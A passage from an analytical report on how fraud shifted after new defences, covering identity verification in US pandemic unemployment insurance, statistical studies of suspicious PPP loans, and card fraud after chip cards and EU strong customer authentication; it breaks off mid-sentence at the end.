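In April 2020, nine of the 48 respondents used an outside company to verify applicants' identities, and at the peak, 38 did. Congress encouraged the change in December 2020, when it required proof of past work and procedures for verifying identity. Some states had acted earlier. One told GAO that it adopted a verification service after a surge of suspicious claims in July 2020, then added a search for bank details and addresses that appeared on several claims.

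These percentages are based on what agencies remembered up to three years later, and GAO did not check the answers. States that answered "yes" had not necessarily checked every claim. Some verified new applicants but not people they had already approved. In one case, a claimant applied in July 2020, a month before the state introduced identity verification. The state never went back to check the claim and paid more than $13,000 over 65 weeks. An unusual number of other claims came from the same single-family address, and records showed that the person whose details were on the claim had a steady income in a distant state.

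This gap helped anyone who had filed early. A group that already had approved claims did not have to beat the new check, sell its accounts or move to another state, because its old claims kept paying out. The models in the previous section leave this out because they treat each case as a single decision. When benefits are paid weekly, much of the fraud can continue without any adaptation unless the defender also applies new checks to existing claims.

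A claim could pass identity verification and still be false. GAO describes an applicant in February 2021 whose identity an outside service confirmed without difficulty. The applicant's other documents showed work in a different state and lower earnings than the application listed. The state still paid more than $13,000 before it suspended the claim in July for lack of proof of residency. The identity check was correct, but only a residency check could show whether the applicant was eligible. Document checks also had weaknesses. One state accepted a tax form with several different fonts and a Social Security number that wasn't the applicant's.

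### What fraudsters did next

The best-known verification company was ID.me, which held contracts with 27 states by mid-2021. Applicants photographed an identity document and took a selfie, and software compared the two faces. Anyone who failed had to speak to an employee by video.

Forum sellers responded quickly. In February 2021, Krebs on Security (2021) reported that methods for bypassing ID.me had become one of the most common products on channels that sold help with false claims. ID.me's chief executive, Blake Hall, later told ProPublica that the company monitored these offers and had not found one that worked. Hall had a commercial interest in saying so, but the buyers' complaints about worthless guides make his claim at least plausible.

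Other responses took more effort. Hall told Krebs on Security that people had appeared on video calls in masks and that the company had blocked at least five large attacks from Nigeria meant to take its service offline. Fraudsters also persuaded real people to complete the check for them. Some victims believed they were applying for a job or collecting a prize, and in some recordings from nursing homes, a person off camera held up the documents and answered for the resident. Other people let fraudsters use their identities for a share of the benefits.

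Under the old system, a thief could file hundreds of claims from a list of stolen details. With verification, each claim might need a living person who resembled the photograph on the document. Hall claimed only to limit each scammer to one false application, not to stop them all. If that was broadly true, the check worked mainly by making each additional identity harder to use, which is how the models predict that a defense can reduce fraud even if it can be beaten.

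Claimants who had already passed the check then became targets. Government Technology's *Hackers Search for New Ways to Divert Colorado UI Checks* (2021), a reprinted Denver Post story, describes criminals who used emails and automated calls to pose as Colorado's labor department and obtain claimants' logins. They then replaced the bank details and waited for the next weekly payment, changing as little as possible so that the claimant would not notice. The problem became common enough that the state added a section to its website for reporting it. ABC7 Chicago's *Illinois IDES unemployment scam sees checks diverted to thieves' bank accounts* describes two women whose payments went to accounts they had not chosen.

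Colorado's experience is a good example of displacement within one program, although officials published no count of how many thieves had changed methods. Stealing claimants' payments was less profitable per victim than filing false claims, because most people noticed a missing payment at once and nearly all did within two weeks, whereas an undetected false claim could pay for more than a year. But the thefts did more immediate harm to honest claimants. Colorado promised to replace stolen payments after an investigation, but people could miss their rent while they waited. Officials in two other states told GAO that they had reduced similar thefts by adding more identity checks.

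Some fraud may also have moved to other programs. LAist reported that California froze 345,000 disability insurance claims in December 2021 on suspicion of fraud. The freeze is weak evidence that fraud moved, because it shows only whom the state suspected. California's earlier freeze of unemployment claims had caught many people who had done nothing wrong.

### What falling payouts can prove

Colorado began widely requiring ID.me identity checks in April 2021. According to CPR News, the state's unemployment payments had averaged $176 million a week and fell nearly 40%, to an average of about $110 million a week, over the next month. Enrollment fell from about 220,000 people to 160,000. The state's senior labor economist said the new check was the main reason. The Colorado Attorney General's Office later said that the improved security had deterred fraudsters.

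Verification could reduce payments by stopping thieves, but it could also block or delay payments to honest people. Some claimants had also found work in the meantime. The weekly total combines all of these effects, so its fall alone is not a measure of how much fraud the check prevented.

There is good evidence that honest people had trouble. CPR News' *What To Know Now That Everyone On Colorado Unemployment Has To Use* (2021) reports that the regular process had not cleared about 16% of Colorado users. They had to wait for a video interview, often five hours or longer, and needed a smartphone or a computer with a camera. Some said ID.me had rejected genuine documents. Others passed the check but still received nothing because another of the state's fraud controls had stopped their claim.

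Colorado's own figures seem to suggest otherwise. Of 1,134,126 claimants the state had referred to ID.me since January 2021, only 137,027 had verified their identities, according to CBS News, and the labor department believed most of the rest were fraudsters. The state had referred about five times as many claimants as were enrolled before the April rollout, so many of these claims were probably not being paid at the time. That makes widespread attempted fraud more believable, but it also means the 88% who had not verified cannot explain a 40% fall in payments. After an early round of invitations, which only 138 people completed, The Colorado Sun (2021) noted that some of the others might not have seen the email.

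California shows how misleading silence can be. The state stopped payments on 1.1 million suspicious claims at the end of 2020 and asked the claimants to prove who they were. The Pacific Coast Business Times' *State says it's still getting a handle on unemployment fraud* (2021) gives the position that February:

| Response by February 2021 | Claimants |
|---|---|
| Verified their identity | About 409,000 |
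| Never opened the email | About 454,000 |
| Gave up or could not verify | 71,000 |
| Started but had not finished | 10,000 |
| Known or suspected fraud | 67,000 |

The published categories do not quite add up to 1.1 million. The Legislative Analyst's Office, which advises California's legislature, found that more than 600,000 workers with legitimate claims eventually unfroze their accounts, after weeks without pay. Fraud therefore made up at most about 45% of the frozen claims, and perhaps much less. An earlier estimate that counted every unverified claimant as a fraudster would have been about 63%. More than half of the claims the state flagged were legitimate, even though fraud was far more common in this program than in most settings where detectors are used.

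California made a similar assumption when it officially estimated fraud in regular state benefits at $1.3 billion. The Legislative Analyst's Office's *Improving California's Unemployment Insurance Program* (2022) explains that the state counted claims as fraudulent if the worker did not confirm their identity when asked. Many of these workers had already used up their benefits and had no reason to reply, while others may have given up after failing to submit their documents. The office considered the state's estimate too high and cited an alternative of perhaps as little as $100 million.

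ID.me's Hall went further, saying the country had lost more than $400 billion. Hall based this on how sharply claims fell after states adopted the service, and on data from five states where more than half of existing claimants did not try to verify their identity. *Chairs Clyburn, Maloney Release Evidence* (2022), from the Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis, reports that the company could not provide a calculation when two congressional committees asked for it. One of the outside estimates ID.me offered in support relied on Hall's figure. GAO's later range is about a quarter to a third of that figure.

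The committees also obtained data from ID.me showing that in April 2021, the average wait for a video interview exceeded four hours in 14 of the 21 states for which the company had data. The average in New Jersey was six minutes, and claimants there could also prove their identity in person through another company. Identity could therefore be checked without long waits. Some refusals had little to do with waiting. NELP's *ID Verification*, a guide by a workers' rights organization, mentions a birth certificate that a reviewer rejected because it had too many folds to be real.

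The strongest evidence in ID.me's favor comes from New York, where new claims for Pandemic Unemployment Assistance fell by 89% after the service went live in late March 2021. If all the earlier applicants had been honest, nearly nine in ten would have had to fail the check, give up or find work at about the same time. ID.me told the committees that only 10% to 15% of its users failed the automated check, so many of the missing applications were very likely false. But some people may have given up before ID.me counted them as users, and the drop in new applications is weak evidence about payments on claims that a state had already approved.

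Better records could have settled much of this dispute. NELP points out that the Labor Department did not count how many people lost benefits because they could not verify their identity. In states that required the check before an application, people who failed it were not counted as denied. A state could have traced a random sample of the people who dropped out at the identity check to find out how many were real claimants. Without such a sample, a fall in payouts does not show whether the check kept out only thieves or legitimate claimants as well.

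### Who is missing from the case files

By January 2023, investigations by the Labor Department's inspector general had led to more than 1,200 indictments or initial charges, according to another GAO report, *Unemployment Insurance*. The office was still opening over 100 new fraud matters a week. But prosecutions cover only a small part of the suspected fraud. State auditors in Washington identified $1.1 billion in possible payments to impostors, and Rufai's $350,763 was about 0.03% of that.

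Court cases probably underrepresent organizers who stayed abroad and groups that were careful. Rufai had filed from abroad for years, and federal agents caught him when he visited his brother in New York. An organizer who never travelled to the United States would have been harder to arrest. Investigators also had more evidence when a group reused an address or email account. The California State Auditor found more than 1,700 claims from one address, a pattern far easier to notice than 1,700 claims with nothing visible in common.

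This limits what the cases can show about how often fraudsters used each method. The Pandemic Response Accountability Committee reviewed 45 prosecutions from April to December 2020. Of these, 78% involved stolen identities, 64% involved two or more conspirators, and 24% involved claims in several states with the same information. With only 45 cases, chance could move these percentages by ten points or more. The review also ended before most states had adopted outside verification, so it cannot show which methods became more common afterwards.

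Some methods are also more likely than others to reach court. The owner of a stolen identity may complain after receiving an unexpected letter or finding their own claim blocked, but a synthetic identity has no owner to complain. People who lend their details for a share of the money have a strong reason to keep quiet, and Hall said that fraudsters told them to claim identity theft if the police came. Stolen identities may therefore be overrepresented in court cases relative to synthetic or borrowed ones, and some apparent victims may have been participants.

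The forums have the opposite bias, because their sellers wanted attention. ProPublica could find many of them by searching for the program's initials. A group with a reliable method and enough stolen identities to use it didn't need to advertise. If it also avoided reusing its details, it could have escaped both the reporters and the police.

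## Statistical studies of pandemic loan records

Loan records also cover borrowers who never faced charges or advertised a method, unlike court files and forum messages. The federal Small Business Administration (SBA) published details of about 11.5 million loans from the Paycheck Protection Program (PPP). Economists have used these records to study how borrowers responded to a new check and how suspicious borrowing spread.

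The Paycheck Protection Program (PPP) lent small businesses about $800 billion to keep paying their staff, and borrowers did not have to repay money spent on wages and certain other costs. Private lenders handled the applications. They earned a fee on each loan while the government covered any losses, so they had little reason to check applications closely. The Small Business Administration promised to audit only loans above $2 million. One man obtained more than $17 million by sending 15 false applications to eight lenders.

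### A new requirement above $150,000

The program ran from April to August 2020 and again from January to May 2021. In the second round, a business that had already borrowed could borrow again only if its revenue had fallen by at least 25% between 2019 and 2020. Only repeat borrowers asking for more than $150,000 had to send proof of the decline with the application, such as bank statements or tax forms. The SBA announced the rule on January 6, 2021, five months after the first round closed, so nobody could have chosen a 2020 loan amount with the rule in mind.

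Aman-Rana, Gingerich and Sukhtankar (2023), in *Screen Now, Save Later?*, used the rule to measure how a demand for documents affects fraud. They could not observe fraud directly, so they looked for irregularities. The most important was overpayment, meaning a loan larger than the rules allowed for the number of employees on the application. The usual formula covered two and a half months of salary, capped at $100,000 a year, plus an allowance for benefits, for a maximum of about $30,000 per employee. A business that reported four employees could borrow at most about $120,000, so a loan of $140,000 would count as an overpayment. They also looked for businesses that received several loans in the same round.

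The researchers used difference-in-differences, which compares the change in a group affected by a rule with the change in an unaffected group. The affected businesses had borrowed more than $150,000 in 2020, and the comparison group had borrowed less. The public records do not give each business a unique ID number, so the researchers matched names and addresses and found 1.49 million businesses that had borrowed in both rounds.

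| Size of 2020 loan | Overpaid in 2020 | Overpaid in 2021 | Change (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above $150,000 | 2.1% | 1.3% | −0.8 |
| $150,000 or less | 0.8% | 0.5% | −0.3 |

Overpayments fell by 0.3 points even among smaller borrowers, who did not have to send proof. If larger borrowers would have improved by the same amount without the rule, the rule accounts for the remaining 0.5 points of their improvement. The researchers found no significant difference between the two groups' trends during 2020, which supports this assumption. But most businesses took only one loan that year, so the trends mostly compare different businesses from month to month.

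### Borrowing just under the limit

In 2020, the number of loans changed smoothly with loan size around $150,000. In 2021, it jumped at and just below that amount and dropped above it. Models of a strategic adversary predict this kind of bunching at a known limit. The excess was clearest between $136,000 and $150,000. Aman-Rana and colleagues counted 8,256 businesses that borrowed more than $150,000 in 2020 and moved into this range in 2021, about 4% of the affected group. Most of the others borrowed above the limit again.

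An honest business might also ask for less to avoid the paperwork. The researchers therefore distinguish the effort of gathering documents, which every borrower faces, from the risk that the documents will expose a lie, which only fraudsters face. About 1.5% of businesses with an overpayment in 2020 bunched, compared with about 0.5% of the rest. If effort were the main deterrent, these rates would be similar. However, businesses that had received several loans in 2020, another irregularity, were not significantly more likely to bunch.

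But comparing 1.5% with 0.5% exaggerates the difference, because only businesses with a 2020 loan above $150,000 could count as bunchers, and overpayments were more common among these businesses. The published averages imply that within this group, about 5% of businesses with an overpayment bunched, compared with 4% of the others. The gap is wider if we count every business whose loan dropped to $150,000 or less, however far it dropped. That includes roughly 19% of businesses with an overpayment and 7% of those without.

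Most of the overpaid businesses that dropped below the limit therefore went well below it, further than they needed to go to avoid sending proof. Some may have become more cautious, and others may have been correcting a mistake. On average, the overpaid businesses in the affected group reported about 18 more employees in 2021 than in 2020. They may have inflated the 2021 number to justify the money, or they may have accidentally understated the 2020 number, in which case the "overpayment" was never fraud.

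First-time borrowers in 2021 also bunched below $150,000, even though the rule applied only to repeat loans. Some may have misunderstood the rule. The SBA had also announced in June 2020 that it would name businesses that borrowed more than $150,000, which gave borrowers another reason to stay under that amount. The University of Virginia's *Pandemic Relief Efforts Help Prove Need for Stricter Applications* quotes the view that the pattern is not a "smoking gun" for any particular firm but is one for evasion overall. The bunching among first-time borrowers makes the claim about overall evasion less certain, because they had no proof requirement to evade.

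### How losses fell despite evasion

Borrowers who evade a check by requesting smaller loans also reduce the program's losses. For example, a business that lowers a false request from $200,000 to $150,000 avoids having to submit documents, but the program loses $50,000 less. Among the businesses that bunched, the share with an overpayment fell from 2.7% in 2020 to 1.0% in 2021, so they were not simply taking the same excess in a smaller loan.

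Aman-Rana and colleagues estimate that the rule cut overpayments by an average of $3,551 for each business in the affected group, which gives a total saving of

$3,551 × 209,482 businesses ≈ $744 million.

They estimate that also applying the rule in 2020 would have brought the total to $1.5 billion. The burden on honest businesses was probably small, because a business that pays taxes already has the necessary documents. The $744 million is less than 0.1% of what the program spent.

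Most of the estimated saving comes from large borrowers. Among businesses with 2020 loans between $100,000 and $200,000, which resemble each other more closely, the reduction was $227 per business, or about $48 million if applied to the whole affected group. That figure is probably too low, since larger borrowers had more to cut, but the $744 million estimate may be too high. The maximum loan fell from $10 million to $2 million in 2021, which could have reduced large overpayments even without the new rule. Some businesses were also in the affected group only because an error or a lie had pushed their 2020 loan above $150,000, and overpayments in a group selected this way tend to be smaller the next time, with or without a new rule. The reduction in the narrower comparison is still statistically significant, so the rule probably did save money, but the amount could be far below $744 million.

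The study could also miss a more organized response. The researchers could not match about 28% of repeat loans to an earlier one. A group that applied under a new company name in 2021 would have looked like one business leaving the program and another joining. It would also have avoided the revenue condition, which did not apply to first-time borrowers. The researchers acknowledge that their measures miss businesses that borrowed under several names. Their results therefore apply best to businesses that kept the same name and address, which professional fraud groups had little reason to do.

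### Other signs of suspicious loans

Griffin, Kruger and Mahajan (2024), in *Is Fraud Contagious?*, examined the same program with a different set of indicators. They flagged a loan as suspicious if it had at least one of these signs:

- a company that was missing from business registers or had an ineligible registration;
- several loans to the same home address;
- unusually high pay per employee for the industry and area;
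- a very different number of employees on an application to another relief program.

The last sign is a mismatch between the numbers of employees a borrower claimed in two programs. The Economic Injury Disaster Loan program, which the SBA ran itself, offered an advance of $1,000 per employee, up to $10,000, that recipients did not have to repay. A dishonest applicant therefore gained by claiming ten employees, whereas the size of a PPP loan depended on payroll. Among PPP borrowers whom the researchers could match to an advance, 8.8% had claimed at least three more employees for the advance than for the loan. Of these, 43% had claimed at least ten for the advance and only one for the loan.

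The researchers flagged 12.4% of PPP loans, or about 1.4 million, as suspicious. In the median county, the suspicious share of loans from online lenders, often called fintech lenders, rose from 6.9% in April 2020 to 28.7% in May 2021. The share for traditional lenders rose from 6.1% to 10.0% over the same period.

This finding and the fall in overpayments in 2021 can both be true, because the two studies count different things and many suspicious loans were too small for the $150,000 rule to affect. For example, Griffin and colleagues describe 4,299 loans of $20,000 from one online lender to supposed insurance agencies in Illinois, nearly all with exactly one employee. Another 938 loans of the same size went to supposed crop farms, mostly with exactly eight employees and concentrated in the county that contains Chicago. Fraudsters may have moved from large loans to small ones when the rule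 took effect, but neither study followed individual fraudsters closely enough to tell. If they did move, the difference-in-differences estimate would overstate the saving, because some of the fraud would have moved to loans the rule did not cover.

Areas with many suspicious PPP loans also showed signs of fraud in other programs. The share of disaster advances that went to people who took no disaster loan was about half in zip codes with few flagged loans and 80% in those with the most. From March to December 2020, counties with high rates of suspicious PPP loans had more new unemployment claims than other counties, although there was no such difference before the pandemic and they had not lost more jobs during it. The same people may have been defrauding several programs at once, as Scattered Canary did, but area totals cannot confirm this.

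### Friends in other cities

To look for methods that passed between people who knew each other, Griffin and colleagues used Facebook friendships to measure the ties between zip codes. The strength of the tie between zip codes i and j is

friendships between i and j / (users in i × users in j).

Dividing the number of friendships by the number of possible pairs of users keeps large places from seeming close to everyone. If two zip codes have 10,000 and 5,000 users and 500 friendships between them, the strength of the tie is 500 / 50 million, or 0.00001.

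The researchers then calculated each zip code's exposure to fraud, the average number of suspicious loans per resident in all other zip codes, weighted by the strength of its ties to each. Suppose a zip code has ties to only two others, one with 4 suspicious loans per 1,000 residents and one with none. If the tie to the first is three times as strong, the exposure is (3 × 4 + 1 × 0) / 4, or 3 per 1,000. They also calculated a similar measure using physical distance instead of friendship.

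Within the same county, zip codes with more exposure to fraud through friendships had many more suspicious loans. For each standard deviation (a measure of how much zip codes typically differ) of additional exposure, suspicious loans per resident rose by 1.07 standard deviations. Once the researchers accounted for friendships, physical closeness to fraud no longer predicted more of it.

To see whether fraud followed these ties over time, they identified the zip codes with the highest rates of suspicious loans in the program's first month. They then matched each of the other zip codes with strong ties to these places to one with weak ties but a similar rate that month. By the end of the program, about 35% of loans were suspicious in the strongly tied zip codes and less than 20% in the weakly tied ones. The gap also appeared when they matched zip codes within the same county, so regional differences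 cannot fully explain it.

The researchers also found 136 public social media groups that discussed relief programs. The groups had 123,263 members, and the researchers matched 17,615 of them to PPP loans by looking for unique names. They checked 200 matches by hand, and at least 86% were correct. Some groups answered ordinary questions about the application, while others had names with words such as "method" or "sauce", the sellers' term for guides to fraud. Members of the groups with such names had much higher rates of suspicious loans. This does not prove that the groups led anyone into fraud, because people who already intended to commit it would be more likely to join.

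Some of these people kept looking for similar opportunities after the program ended. Griffin and colleagues ranked the relief groups by their members' rate of suspicious loans. In the top quarter of groups, 9.6% of members later joined groups that discussed suspicious financial schemes in 2022 or 2023, compared with 1.1% in the bottom quarter. This fits the prediction that people move to another target when a channel closes, though joining a group is not evidence of a second fraud.

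### Are connected places merely alike?

Suspicious loans could follow social ties even if nobody had passed on a method, because friends tend to resemble each other. For example, poverty might lead to both more fraud and more friendships with people in other poor areas. Griffin and colleagues tested this explanation in several ways.

Accounting for income, poverty, education, unemployment, population density and the share of non-white residents barely changed the link between exposure and suspicious loans, which fell from 1.11 to 1.07 standard deviations. The researchers calculate that unmeasured differences would need roughly three to six times as much influence as the measured ones to explain the whole link. They also built a measure of exposure based on demographic similarity instead of friendship. It predicted suspicious loans when used alone, but not once they included the friendship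 measure.

To rule out shared local experiences, such as an advertising campaign in one city, as the cause of the pattern, the researchers used only ties to places more than 500 miles away. The link remained about as strong. National campaigns are still a possible explanation, because two online lending platforms advertised heavily on social media, and their advertisements could have reached similar people in distant cities at the same time.

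The details of the loans are harder to explain by similarity between areas alone. Counties with stronger ties to the Chicago area had more loans that matched on lender, amount, supposed industry and number of employees. Shared poverty or distrust of the government would not lead residents of two areas to invent insurance agencies with identical figures. Someone could have shared a template with friends, or a single preparer could have filed applications for clients in several cities. Either would mean that a method had spread through social ties, but only a preparer working across several cities would resemble an organized group.

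### How much of this was organized

The warning signs do not prove fraud. Arizent's *An avalanche of fraud buried a small-business relief program* describes an early dispute over similar signs, in which the SBA replied that many of the loans its inspector general had flagged were legitimate. Online lenders also had reason to object, since the Texas researchers had found that suspicious loans were concentrated among them. Texas McCombs' *Uncovering COVID-19 Loan Fraud Schemes* reports that a fintech lawyer sent a threatening letter to the university's president in August 2021, shortly before the researchers released an earlier study. Griffin also has a commercial interest in the subject, because he owns companies that investigate financial fraud.

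Some outside evidence supports the flags. The researchers used them to estimate PPP fraud at about $64 billion, and the inspector general separately identified $64 billion in potentially fraudulent loans. A congressional investigation also focused on many of the lenders the researchers had singled out. The *Review of Financial Studies* has since accepted Griffin and colleagues' work on social ties. Fortune (2026) describes a later University of Texas study in the *Journal of Financial Economics* that links widespread PPP fraud to home prices about 5.8% higher on average. In July 2026, the National Bureau of Economic Research still listed Aman-Rana and colleagues' study as a working paper.

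Even if most of the flags are right, most of these borrowers probably did not belong to professional rings. The social media matches include only people who borrowed in their own names, which a professional group with stolen identities would avoid. Someone who copies a friend's application and takes $20,000 once is more an opportunist than an organized criminal. But that person can use a method someone else discovered, so one group's discovery can lead to far more fraud than the group could commit itself.

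The clearest sign of organization comes from the disaster loans, because the SBA recorded the agents who helped people apply. Griffin and colleagues studied 712 agents who had each handled at least 25 loans. About a quarter had no suspicious loans, while 75 had a suspicious rate of at least 15%. If suspicious loans had been spread randomly among agents, only about ten would have had a rate that high. For each ten-percentage-point increase in the suspicious share of an agent's past loans, the agent's next loan was about five percentage points more likely to be suspicious. Some of these agents may have been deceived by their clients. Still, starting with the 75 agents would give investigators far fewer people to examine than starting with the 1.4 million flagged PPP loans, and would make them more likely to find someone who was helping many others commit fraud.

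## Card fraud before and after new defences

The loan records showed less suspicious lending above one limit but not where the fraud went. Card companies can at least track total fraud across shops, online payments and cash machines, because they record where each payment took place. Their figures cover two large changes in security: the chip, which made cards hard to copy, and Europe's rule that customers must often give a second proof of identity when they pay.

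### What a chip prevents

The magnetic strip on a card carries the same data every time, so a thief who copies the strip has a working copy of the card. A chip holds a secret key that it shares with the bank, and uses the key to compute a code from the details of each transaction. The bank checks this code, so a code from one payment should not work for another. *Chip and Skim* (2012), a paper on the security of these cards, explains that the chip protects against counterfeiting and the PIN against the use of stolen cards. Neither protects against fraud when a buyer types the card's details into a website.

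Britain finished introducing chip cards in 2005. Counterfeit fraud rose at first, because the cards still had magnetic strips and some machines still accepted them. Criminals also moved to internet, mail and telephone payments. Total fraud fell after 2008, which *Chip and Skim* attributes to better detection at the banks, fewer cash machines that accepted the strip, and stricter treatment of customers who disputed payments. The stricter treatment may have reduced recorded fraud more than actual fraud.

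King (2019), in *The Future of U.S. Fraud in a Post-EMV Environment*, follows the British figures for another seven years. (EMV is the technical standard for chip cards.)

| Losses on UK cards | 2010 | 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfeit cards | £47.6 million | £24.2 million |
| Lost or stolen cards | £44.2 million | £92.5 million |
| Online, telephone and mail payments | At most £273 million | £409.4 million |
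| All card fraud | £365.2 million | £566.0 million |

Subtracting the first two rows from the total gives the upper limit for online, telephone and mail fraud in 2010. Fraud on these remote payments accounts for at least two thirds of the increase in card fraud over the period.

Most of the fall in counterfeiting came in 2016 and 2017, long after British cards had chips. The cards had remained exposed wherever shops still relied on the magnetic strip, and by then most counterfeit fraud on them took place abroad. King suggests that this fraud fell because other countries, especially the United States, were adopting chips too.

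To speed up the change, the American card networks made shops without chip terminals liable for fraud that the card's issuer would previously have paid for. This rule took effect in October 2015, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City. Visa reported that counterfeit fraud fell by 70% between December 2015 and September 2017 as merchants upgraded, according to the news site SecurityWeek.

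King gives Federal Reserve figures for all US cards, here in cents lost per $100 spent:

| Type of payment | 2015 | 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| In person | 12.2 | 9.3 |
| Remote | 15.5 | 18.7 |

Total losses still rose, from $7.1 billion to $7.5 billion, and remote payments accounted for nearly $4.6 billion of the 2016 figure.

### Did chips push fraud online?

Retail associations had warned that chips would only move fraud from shops to online purchases. They had an interest in arguing this, because merchants had to install the new terminals. American Banker's *Common knowledge was wrong* describes merchants and card networks as divided over the cause even after counterfeiting had fallen sharply.

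Several analysts supported the retailers. Michael Reitblat, who runs Forter, told SearchSecurity that chips had caused online attack rates to start spiking in late 2015, and that the rates were still two and a half times their earlier level despite a decline in 2017. Forter sells fraud protection to online shops, so it benefits if they expect more fraud. An analyst at the research firm Aite Group told American Banker, in *Can we blame EMV for rising online fraud?*, that online fraud was growing faster than online shopping in several countries.

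The other side pointed out that online fraud had existed before chip cards and was bound to grow as people shopped online more. American Banker also blamed large data breaches, which gave criminals more card details. A Visa executive said in 2017 that online fraud was rising in dollars but not as a percentage of total sales.

Losses equal spending multiplied by the fraud rate, so growth in spending can explain higher losses but not a higher rate. It explains most of the change in British losses after 2010. Losses rose by 55% between 2010 and 2017, but the rate for all card payments fell from 7.4 to 7.0 pence per £100, so spending must have grown by about 64%.

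The American figures for 2016 fit displacement better. If the remote fraud rate had stayed at 15.5 cents, remote losses that year would have been about $3.8 billion, or $0.8 billion less than they were. If the in-person rate had stayed at 12.2 cents, in-person losses would have been about $0.9 billion higher. The extra remote fraud was therefore nearly as large as the saving in shops. Almost complete displacement would produce this result, but the estimate uses a single year and assumes that neither rate would have changed without chips. Data breaches could also have raised the remote rate.

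A better test would compare customers whose banks issued chip cards early with similar customers whose banks issued them late. Growth in online shopping should affect both groups alike, but displacement should raise the online fraud rate first among customers who got chips early. The test would probably understate displacement, because criminals who give up counterfeiting can use any bank's card numbers online, including those of the late group.

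Javelin, a research firm, made a rough version of this comparison. It found that people whose chip cards had been misused were considerably more likely to be victims of online fraud, which is consistent with displacement. But they did not necessarily experience much less fraud in shops, where displacement should have reduced it. People with chip cards may also have shopped online more.

Australia is a cleaner case because its shops adopted chips before its cash machines did. The card networks made shops liable in 2013 and 2014, while cash machines had until the end of 2016. According to King, counterfeit fraud rose after the first change because criminals could still use copied cards at cash machines. In 2017, after the second deadline, it fell to its lowest level since the move to chips began. Growth in online shopping cannot explain that sequence. Online fraud also rose sharply in 2014,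 but as elsewhere, it is hard to tell how much of that rise came from criminals moving online and how much from growth in online shopping.

### How often crime moves

Criminologists have studied displacement for decades, mostly in burglary, car theft and other crimes tied to a place. Hesseling (1994), in *Displacement*, reviewed 55 studies of crime prevention. Researchers found no displacement in 22 of them and some in the other 33, but never enough to cancel the whole benefit.

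*Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits* (Guerette and Bowers, 2009) reviewed 102 evaluations of measures that made particular crimes harder or riskier. Of the 574 checks for displacement in these evaluations, 26% found it and 27% found the opposite, a fall in crime beyond the measure's intended target. These percentages are shares of the checks, not of the crime. In 13 studies that allowed an estimate of the net effect, less crime tended to move to nearby areas than was prevented.

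Card fraud may move more readily than burglary. A burglar who changes neighbourhoods has to travel and learn a new area, while someone who already has stolen card details can try them at a shop on another continent. In the terms of the earlier models, switching is easy and the second channel is still profitable. However, someone skilled at making counterfeit cards would lose more by switching than someone who buys and sells card numbers.

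Fraud can also do less harm to cardholders when it moves online. *Estimating the Social Cost of Corporate Data Breaches* (2026) finds that American identity-theft victims paid less out of pocket in 2016 than in 2014. It suggests that chips played a large part, because criminals moved to online fraud, which banks often reimburse more quickly. A victim who still has the card can more easily show that someone else made an online purchase. However, the shift in liability came late in this period, and banks were improving their detection at the same time. Reimbursed losses also still fall on a bank or merchant.

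### Asking for a second proof of identity

Online payments needed a different defence, called strong customer authentication. It requires two different kinds of proof from options such as a password, the customer's phone or a fingerprint. For remote payments, European rules also tie the resulting code to the amount and the recipient, so that a criminal cannot reuse it for a different payment.

France widely used such checks before EU law required them. By 2017, 73% of French merchants supported an online authentication system, which covered 41% of payments made without the card present. King reports that the fraud rate on these payments fell sharply in 2016 and 2017. Cheques were the only payment method with more fraud in 2017, up 9% to €296 million. Some fraudsters may have moved to cheques, but we cannot confirm this from the totals.

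The EU requirement took effect in 2020. The *2025 Report on Payment Fraud* (2025), by the European Banking Authority (EBA) and the European Central Bank (ECB), covers 2022 to 2024, using data they collected from banks and other payment companies across the European Economic Area (the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway). The data can be used to compare payments with and without the second proof, but they start too late to show what fraud was like before the requirement.

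In 2024, the fraud rate for card payments within the area was twice as high without strong authentication as with it. For payments to recipients outside the area, where the law may not require strong authentication, the fraud rate by value was three times as high without it.

As a share of spending, card fraud was also 17 times higher on payments to recipients outside the area than on domestic payments. EBA (2025) cites this difference as evidence that the requirement works, but authentication can explain only part of it, because even authenticated payments had much higher fraud rates when the recipient was outside the area. Criminals may prefer shops in countries where banks cooperate less, and customers may use shops outside the area for different kinds of purchase.

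Bank transfers show the opposite pattern, with higher fraud rates among authenticated payments. The EBA and ECB attribute this to the kinds of transfer made without authentication, which include payments between a customer's own accounts and payments through secure corporate systems. Few criminals can profit from either. Comparing payments with and without a defence can therefore be misleading if riskier payments are more likely to receive it.

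### Payments that skip the check

European rules let payment companies skip the second proof for some transactions, partly to keep ordinary purchases quick. These exemptions include small payments and online payments of up to €500 that the company's own analysis rates as low-risk. The requirement also doesn't apply to some other payments, such as those a merchant initiates under an earlier agreement. In 2024, only 40% of electronic card payments had strong authentication, though they accounted for 64% of the total value.

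The two authorities suggest that criminals target the payments most likely to skip the check. Their figures for remote card payments give the fraud rate for each reason:

| Reason for no second proof | First half of 2022 | Second half of 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Low value | 0.12% | 0.11% |
| Recipient the customer has marked as trusted | 0.10% | 0.02% |
| Recurring payment | 0.08% | 0.13% |
| Secure corporate system | 0.01% | 0.02% |
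| Low risk in the company's analysis | 0.10% | 0.08% |
| Payment initiated by the merchant | 0.12% | 0.12% |
| Other | 0.14% | 0.16% |

The EBA and ECB compare these rates with 0.033%, the average for all card payments in 2024. That average includes purchases in shops, where fraud is much rarer. The average for remote card payments was 0.091%, so most exempt categories look only moderately worse than remote payments in general, and the low-risk category looks slightly better.

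The table also shows no general rise in fraud among exempt payments between 2022 and 2024. Fraud became more common among recurring payments, fell sharply among payments to trusted recipients and barely changed among small ones. If criminals moved to exempt payments when the law took effect, most of that movement probably happened before these figures begin. There is stronger evidence that fraud is concentrated among payments that skip the check than that it was still moving to them during this period.

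Average amounts don't settle the question either. The average fraudulent card payment was €76 in 2024, and the authorities think such low values could reflect attempts to avoid authentication or detection. But the average ordinary card payment was even lower, at about €36. To test whether fraudulent payments bunch below the exemption limits, researchers would need counts just below and just above each limit, as in the loan studies.

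Misapplied exemptions may also have left gaps in protection. Payment companies classified 26% of the remote card payments made without strong authentication as outside the requirement. The authorities considered this share high, given their guidance, and called for further investigation.

### When the customer authorizes the fraud

A criminal can get past a second identity check by persuading the account holder to complete it. The criminal may pose as a bank employee, a supplier or a romantic partner and convince the victim to send a transfer. The check succeeds because the account holder is making the payment from their own device.

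Such manipulation accounted for 65% of the value of fraudulent bank transfers in 2023 and 74% in 2024. Over the same year, the value of all fraudulent transfers rose by 24% to €2.5 billion. Combining these figures gives approximate amounts for each kind:
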